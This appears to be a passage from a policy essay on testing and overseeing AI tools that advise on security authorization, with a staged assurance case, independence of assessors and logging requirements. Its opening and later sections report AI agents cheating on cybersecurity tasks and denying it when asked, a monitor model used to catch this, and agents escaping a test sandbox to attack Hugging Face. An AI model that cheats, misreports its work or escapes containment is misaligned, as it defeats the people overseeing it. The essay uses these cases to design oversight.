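Asking the agent whether it did the work is a poor check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). To measure cheating, AISI had another model review an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but it still treats its figures as lower bounds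 because the monitor may miss some cases.

The agency should therefore take its proof from a source the agent can't write to. For a backup drill, that could be the backup server's log and a random code that staff planted in the data beforehand. The monitor needs protection too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) includes validating and securing monitors among its ten practices, though it is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents.

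### A staged assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It states a claim, the evidence for it and what would overturn it. Agencies could build one in stages, so that the tool gains influence only as the evidence accumulates. The numbers in this proposal are starting points that an authorizing official could change, but only before the results come in.

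| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Advance if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | The tool detects serious faults of known kinds | Replays, 300 varied faults, unbroken copies, attacks on the tool | It misses no serious fault and has its own ATO | It reports a test that it did not run |
| 2. Shadow mode on low-impact, unclassified systems | It works on live data | 1,000 changes, with experts reviewing every alarm and 390 cleared changes | The experts find no false clearance, and staff can handle the alarms | Evidence goes missing without the tool noticing |
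| 3. Visible advice on the same systems | Officials decide better with it than without it | Cases assigned at random to review with or without the advice | Officials accept fewer unacceptable risks, without longer delays | Officials sign too many planted errors |
| 4. Visible advice on moderate-impact systems | The benefit holds where harm is greater | New faults and a new shadow period on those systems | Results match stage 3, and an outside reviewer agrees | One serious false clearance that a careful assessor would have caught |
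| 5. Automatic continuation of a few routine changes | The tool applies signed limits correctly without a person | 3,000 tests of those changes, and drills in reversing them | No further stage; the official renews permission yearly | Any serious false clearance, or an update that nobody approved |

Low-impact, unclassified systems make sense as a starting point, and Carroll would also try reciprocity agents there first. Mistakes on these systems do less harm, and staff can discuss them openly. But success at that level is limited evidence about the next, because moderate-impact systems have more controls and connections, and their owners have more to gain from a favorable verdict. Stage 4 therefore requires new faults instead of counting the old 300 again.

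Stage 2 would require experts to examine 140 alarms and 390 cleared changes, given the error rates in the earlier example. At an hour each, the 530 reviews would take about a quarter of one person's working year. An agency that can't spare that time could share the work with others that use the same tool, or limit the tool to a role that needs less proof, such as collecting evidence.

Withdrawal should automatically send the tool back a stage, without a committee first having to agree that the problem is serious. The agency must then re-review what the tool has cleared since its last good test, so it needs to keep enough trained reviewers to take over. It should also run drills to measure how quickly it detects a failure, its ability to override the tool, and how long it takes to switch the tool off. All three affect the chance that somebody or something acts on a failed output. Srivastava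 and Sah show that, under their assumptions, this equals the chance that the failure causes harm.

### Why nuclear command stays out

Some systems should never enter the sequence. Carroll would keep reciprocity agents away from nuclear command, control and communications, and would also keep a list of systems exempt from automatic acceptance of another service's authorization. The list could include next-generation piloted fighters and old systems that nobody has modernized. Carroll gives part of the reasoning in a reply to a proposal to skip assessment and fine vendors if something goes wrong, arguing that a fine can't make up for the loss of life or of a military operation.

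Carroll's argument also applies to tools that recommend authorization decisions, though Carroll doesn't discuss them. A staged approach depends on tolerating some early mistakes and learning from them, which no agency could accept for nuclear command systems. Testing couldn't provide enough evidence either. If the acceptable miss rate were one in a million, the agency would need about three million independent tests without a miss, and nobody could invent that many realistic and different faults. Even if the tool's advice were perfect, adding these systems' weaknesses to a central store would create another danger.

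The exclusion would cover AI recommendations and connections to the shared store. Simple automated tests inside the protected network can still help the people who assess these systems, so exclusion need not leave the systems with only the slow, fallible human process that the tool was supposed to improve.

Agencies should exclude every class of system from a recommending tool until someone has produced evidence to support using it on that class. Carroll would do the opposite and make officials lobby to put a system on the exempt list, in order to create a bias toward rapid adoption.

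### Who should do the testing

M-25-21 requires only a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI. That person may report to the same executive who bought the tool. For stages 1 and 2, a better choice is an assessor who is independent of the vendor, the program office and the chief information officer. The assessor would choose the test cases and send the results unedited to the authorizing official. The agency's inspector general could then check whether officials followed the conditions for advancing and withdrawing.

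An evaluator's funding also affects its independence. According to Faisal, Gray Swan covers the cost of its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private testing. An agency can use a vendor's own results to decide which products to test, but shouldn't count them as evidence for moving a tool between stages.

Few agencies could write 300 varied faults by themselves. A joint laboratory, perhaps under NIST, could maintain a large secret collection of faults and test each new version of the tool once for all agencies. Agencies would still need to add faults from their own systems, because a tool could do well on the shared collection and fail on a local configuration the laboratory had never seen.

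The testers also need a secure test environment. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessment agent that can attack a copy of the benefits website must have no way to reach the real one.

### What to log

Suppose someone steals applicants' records in March through an account that should have been closed in January. Investigators will want to know whether the tool had the account list, whether it noticed the account, what it recommended and what the official saw. To answer, they need a record of each recommendation that includes:

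- the trigger, and the time the review began
- the evidence itself or a sealed copy, with the time of collection and the source
- the inventory in use, and every server or data source that did not report
- the version of the model, its instructions, the thresholds and the risk limit
- every command the agent ran and the response it received, recorded by separate software
- the full output, including probabilities, objections and any decision to abstain
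- what the official opened, for how long, what the official signed and why
- later corrections, with the name of whoever made them

Keeping only the inputs isn't enough, because a language model can give a different answer when staff rerun the same case. Investigators also can't rely on asking the model in April why it cleared the website in January. It would write a plausible explanation, which might have nothing to do with how it produced the original verdict.

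The agency should store the log where neither the tool nor the team under review can alter it, and keep it for at least as long as an intrusion might go undetected. The log records the same weaknesses as the central store, so it needs the same protection. The agency should also record any access to the log.
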